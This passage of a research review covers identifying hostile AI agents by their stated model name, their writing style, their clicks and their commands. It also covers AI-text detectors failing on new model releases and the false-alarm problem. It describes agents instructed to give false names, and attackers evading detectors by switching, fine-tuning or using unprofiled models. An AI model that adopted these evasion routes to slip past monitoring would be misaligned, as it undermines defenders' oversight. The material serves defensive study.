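| Style only, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Both combined | 90–91% | 92% |

Most of the success comes from simply asking. Identification by style alone was correct in 36% to 54% of sessions, far above the 7% expected from guessing but too low to rely on. Accuracy also varied a lot between models. Across all the tests with familiar conditions, it was 81% for Grok 4.6 and only 21% for GLM-5.3.

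The agents answered because the question looked like part of the connection procedure. In a separate comparison, five models gave their true names in 14 of 15 sessions when the server required a name. When the researchers instead planted a written instruction to report its name, no agent gave its true name in 30 sessions, and every agent recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it.

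Shibboleth can recognise harnesses too. Harnesses differ in details such as how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they hide passwords from the model. A fourth decoy measures these differences, and it picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of sessions.

### Names of retired models

Agents often gave several names in one session, and many were out of date. At some point, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve called themselves GPT-4o. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different spellings and gave its true name only once.

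*Say Shibboleth* suggests that the old names are common in training data, or that some models learned them from other models' outputs. The first explanation is consistent with a training cutoff, because people write most of the text about a model after its release. A model's own name is therefore rare in its training data, while the names of models from two years earlier are common. Shibboleth therefore ignores names on a list of retired models and placeholders and takes the first valid name that remains. This raised the share of correct names from 76% to 89%.

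A caller that claims to be a model that is no longer available is probably an AI agent answering from its training data. This is one of the few cases in which the knowledge cutoff can expose an attacker. A harmless agent would make the same mistake, though, so the mistake doesn't show that the caller is hostile.

### Agents told to give a false name

An attacker who expects the question can tell the agent to give a false name. The researchers tested this with six models on the change-approval decoy, using three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92% of sessions, so the share of correct stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models by their writing style fell only from 81% to 77%.

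Those style figures are much higher than the 54% in the main test on the same decoy. This experiment covered six models and one task, and the stored profiles already included all of them. The results are good evidence that a false name does little to disguise a model's style, but weak evidence of how often style would identify an unfamiliar attacker.

The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8% at first, because it trusted any valid name. Accuracy rose to 79% when the researchers accepted a name only if they had a stored profile for that model, and used style otherwise. This result depended on the choice of false names, none of which belonged to the 15 models. The rule would have accepted a false name that did. Defenders would do better to check every stated name against the style.

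### Clicks, commands and coding habits

Models can be fingerprinted by their actions as well as their writing. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. They treat fingerprinting as a threat to ordinary users, because a hostile website could identify their agents, but the method would work just as well for a defender.

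The headline result of up to 96% is the F1 score for the easiest model to recognise. The average over all 14 was 73% to 79%, depending on the task. The scores fell sharply when the conditions changed:

| Training sessions | Test sessions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One task, 14 models | Same task | 73–79% |
| One task, 14 models | Another task on the same website | 41–56% |
| Both tasks on one website, 14 models | Either of those tasks | 71–81% |
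| One website, 14 models | The other website | 26–30% |
| One harness, 6 models | Same harness | 80–83% |
| One harness, 6 models | Another harness | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses, 6 models | Either harness | 74–81% |

Guessing among six models would score about 17%, so a detector trained on one harness was useless on the other. Shibboleth's style profiles lost at most four points in the same situation. The difference makes sense because a harness determines which actions are possible and affects how long each one takes, but leaves the model's prose mostly unchanged.

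Recognizing a model from its clicks also takes time. The average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. A fast intruder could do a lot of damage before the defender had recorded enough events to recognize it.

Detectors can also identify a model's family from the commands it types on a compromised machine, at least in an easy test. *Say Shibboleth* cites a study by Ediga and Chattopadhyay in which a detector identified the right family in 98% of sessions on a decoy. The study covered a single scenario and seven models, each from a different family. A DeepSeek model and a Claude model are easier to tell apart than two versions of DeepSeek.

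In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind coding agents by how the agents check their work, recover from errors and handle conflicting instructions. Their method picked the right one of 24 models 91% to 99% of the time, using separate reference data for each of three harnesses. The tester has to set the agent's tasks, which nobody can do with an intruder. Still, the result suggests that a model's habits appear throughout its work, not only in its prose.

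### Do detectors of AI-written text survive new models?

Detectors of AI-written text have had to deal with new model releases for longer than any other detectors trained on a known model's outputs. Most are designed for essays and scientific papers. They are of little direct use against intruders, since plenty of honest email is also written with AI, but they show how well a detector trained on one model works on the next.

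Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 summaries of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. The models came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and were released between June 2023 and August 2026. They then trained detectors on different sets of versions and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written summaries.

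Detectors trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. Because a new version usually appears before anyone has trained a detector on its outputs, the researchers also trained detectors only on earlier versions from the same company. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

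These detectors worked through many releases and then failed at a few large changes, rather than getting gradually worse. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onwards, whereas one trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8, several releases later. Detectors trained on the newest OpenAI models also missed almost all of GPT-4's rewrites, so an attacker could escape a badly maintained detector by using either an old model or a new one.

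School essays show a similar pattern. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that detectors built for earlier generations of models often perform poorly on text from newer ones, although detection transfers well among related GPT models.

Vocabulary explained much of the pattern. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two sets of texts use each word. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average,

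JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

where D measures how far one set of frequencies is from another. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common. Detectors transferred worse as the divergence rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85, and GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two versions furthest from their predecessors. A defender could use this as an early warning by collecting some text from a new model on its release day and measuring how far its vocabulary has moved.

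The commercial detector Pangram 3.3.2 also missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but only 6.5% of GPT-5's. It wrongly flagged one human-written summary in 5,000. Its maker retired that version on 30 September 2026.

The newest evidence is more favourable. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did equally well with a simple prompt and no special training. On 200 stories newer than the models' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction. One author works for Pangram's maker, but the results don't favour its product over general models.

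The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nakajima and Mizuno tested AI rewrites of human work, while the 97% figure is for texts that a model had both planned and written. When Desai and colleagues tested leading models on AI prose that expressed human ideas, including lightly edited texts, the models labelled the prose correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. A general model trained on a huge range of AI text also probably copes better with new styles than a small detector trained on one company's models. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of detector on the same sequence of model releases.

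Identifying which company's model wrote a text is harder than detecting that AI wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no detector did better than 35% on texts from eight other companies. The leading models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. This matters for security because many of the models that attackers can download come from those other companies.

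### Detectors inside AI companies

A company that hosts a model receives everything in the model's context, so it sees much more of an attack than the victim does. When it catches someone misusing the model, it can ban the account and use the conversations to train a classifier to detect similar activity in other accounts.

Anthropic described this process in its threat intelligence report of August 2025. The company had found someone using Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity, and shared technical details with the authorities.

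Such a detector should lose less accuracy after a new release than one based on a model's style, because many of the clues are in the user's requests. Someone who asks one model for help with extortion will probably make similar requests to the next. The company can also run its new model before launch to collect examples.

The main weakness is that the examples come only from misuse that the company has caught. If it catches mostly careless attackers, the classifier learns to recognize careless misuse. It might then detect nearly all known cases but few unknown ones, and the company would have no easy way to tell. The company also can't see misuse when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

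### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 sessions, it catches 90 of the 100 hostile ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

In general, if b is the share of sessions that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of ordinary sessions that it flags,

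share of alarms that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

Raising the detection rate d from 90% to 100% only increases the share of correct alarms from 8.3% to 9.1%. With d still at 90%, lowering the false alarm rate a to 0.1% increases that share to 47%, and lowering it to 0.01% increases the share to 90%. A detector for this job therefore has to flag ordinary sessions very rarely, even if that means missing some attacks.

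Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect on a related problem, spotting legitimate agents that an attacker has taken over, in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of their detectors did well on a common measure, rating a hijacked session as more suspicious than one that was not hijacked 88% of the time. But when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms were correct, which is about 12 false alarms for each correct one. In the published evaluations they reviewed, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test sessions, which almost completely hides the problem.

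Fingerprinting also can't distinguish hostile users from innocent ones running the same model. If 1,000 DeepSeek agents visit a shop's website in a day and one of them is hostile, a perfect DeepSeek detector flags all 1,000, because it detects habits that every copy shares regardless of what the user wants.

Decoys avoid much of this problem because they attract few honest visitors. *Honeypots for AI Agents* puts their false-alarm rate near zero, though Ghifiardi's decoys also caught a legitimate agent. Even if only half of a decoy's visitors are hostile, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the first example are correct.

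Defenders can also first decide that a session is hostile and then use the fingerprint to learn more about it. They could compare the session with other break-ins, warn the company that hosts the model, or test their defences against the same model and harness. These uses don't require the fingerprint to distinguish good visitors from bad ones.

### When the attacker changes the model or the harness

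An attacker who switches to another known model gains little if the defenders have a profile for it too. But a longer list of profiles makes identification harder. In the browser study, average F1 fell from about 97% with two candidate models to between 74% and 78% with 14.

A model with no profile is a worse problem, because the detector may wrongly name the closest match. Wang, Xie and colleagues added a check for models without reference data. It classified models as known or unknown with about 80% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. Lugoloobi and colleagues got weaker and very uneven results. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the easiest models to recognise when the detector had a profile of it, but without one, the detector was worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four tasks.

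Changing the harness defeats a detector based on clicks and timing until the defender collects sessions from the new harness, but it has much less effect on writing style. New instructions have a similar effect. When the browser researchers gave four models a fixed procedure for shopping, a detector trained on sessions with the original instructions fell from 92% to 44%. Retraining on the new sessions raised it to 96%, which shows that the models' habits had changed but still differed from one another.

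Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples, is more serious because it changes the model's weights. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well the fingerprints of attacking agents survive it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and found that similar models, and models trained on another model's outputs, behave more alike. This suggests that a lightly fine-tuned model would still resemble the original. But Wang, Xie and colleagues cite work in which a service tuned a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint, so someone who sets out to change a model's habits probably can.

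Fine-tuning is mostly open to people who have the weights. Anyone can download GLM 5.3 and train it further, but customers of a hosted model can do only what the company allows. Fine-tuning also makes the attacker's model different from the one defenders have been studying. If the attacker then freezes the new version and runs hundreds of copies, their outputs will again share patterns, but defenders will have to start collecting examples from real attacks.

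### The first days after a release

Defenders have no profile of a new model on the day it comes out, but they can build one quickly. Lugoloobi and colleagues collected about 14,700 sessions from 14 models in about three days, and paid $2,890 for the models they accessed through a company's service. At that rate, one new model would take roughly five hours. Training the detector took three seconds, and about a third of the sessions would have produced one nearly as good. Shibboleth needs only a few sessions for each new model and no retraining.

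If a defender takes a week to notice a release, sample the model and install the new profile, an attacker who changes model every ten weeks (the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2) goes unrecognized 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for an attacker who keeps one model for a year. The defender's advantage depends on frozen weights. If copies kept learning after release, they could diverge, and a profile made in June might not fit any of them by December.

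Apart from the retired names, these detectors don't depend on how old the model's knowledge is. Defenders can sample a model with a June cutoff as easily as one with a January cutoff. An attacker who always uses the newest model is harder to recognise because defenders have had less time to study it.

Keeping old profiles while adding new ones also has drawbacks. Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each of their 23 versions and flagged a text if any detector raised an alarm. They caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human-written texts, although each detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%. (If the detectors' errors had been independent, they would have flagged about 21%, or 1 − 0.99²³.) A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human texts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's texts.

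Defenders also have to keep the detector private. If attackers can buy or download it, they can run it thousands of times too, and the asymmetry disappears. *Say Shibboleth* calls deception a depreciating asset for this reason. The paper's published code includes a system in which AI agents design decoys, test them against attacking agents and revise them. A defender can use it to make private decoys that attackers have not seen and future models have not been trained on.

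### Models that defenders cannot run

Everything so far assumes that defenders have access to the attacker's model. Many cannot access restricted models such as Claude Mythos 5, and no outsider can access a developer's unreleased models or a model that a government or criminal group has trained for itself. If someone stole the weights of an unreleased model, only its developer would have the samples needed to recognise its outputs.

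Refusals cause a milder version of the problem. Shibboleth left out most of the strongest closed models because they refused the attack tasks, and tested Claude Opus 5 through a programme for approved security work. If a model refuses attackers as reliably as it refuses researchers, defenders lose nothing by having no profile of it. The missing profile matters if an attacker has access that the defenders lack.

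Defenders could collect samples of such a model's ordinary work instead. Shibboleth's style profiles lost at most nine points on an unfamiliar kind of attack task, so a profile made from harmless writing might help detect an attacking agent. However, office work and an intrusion differ more than any tasks the researchers compared. Detectors based on clicks would probably fail, because they transferred badly even between two tasks on the same website.

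Asking an agent which model it runs on requires no samples of that model's output. In a small trial on the open internet, Shibboleth's decoys recorded real attack attempts, and one of the agents identified itself as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had tested neither the model nor the harness. This method works only until attackers learn to expect the question. If nobody else can run the attacker's model, defenders would then have no style profile to use instead.
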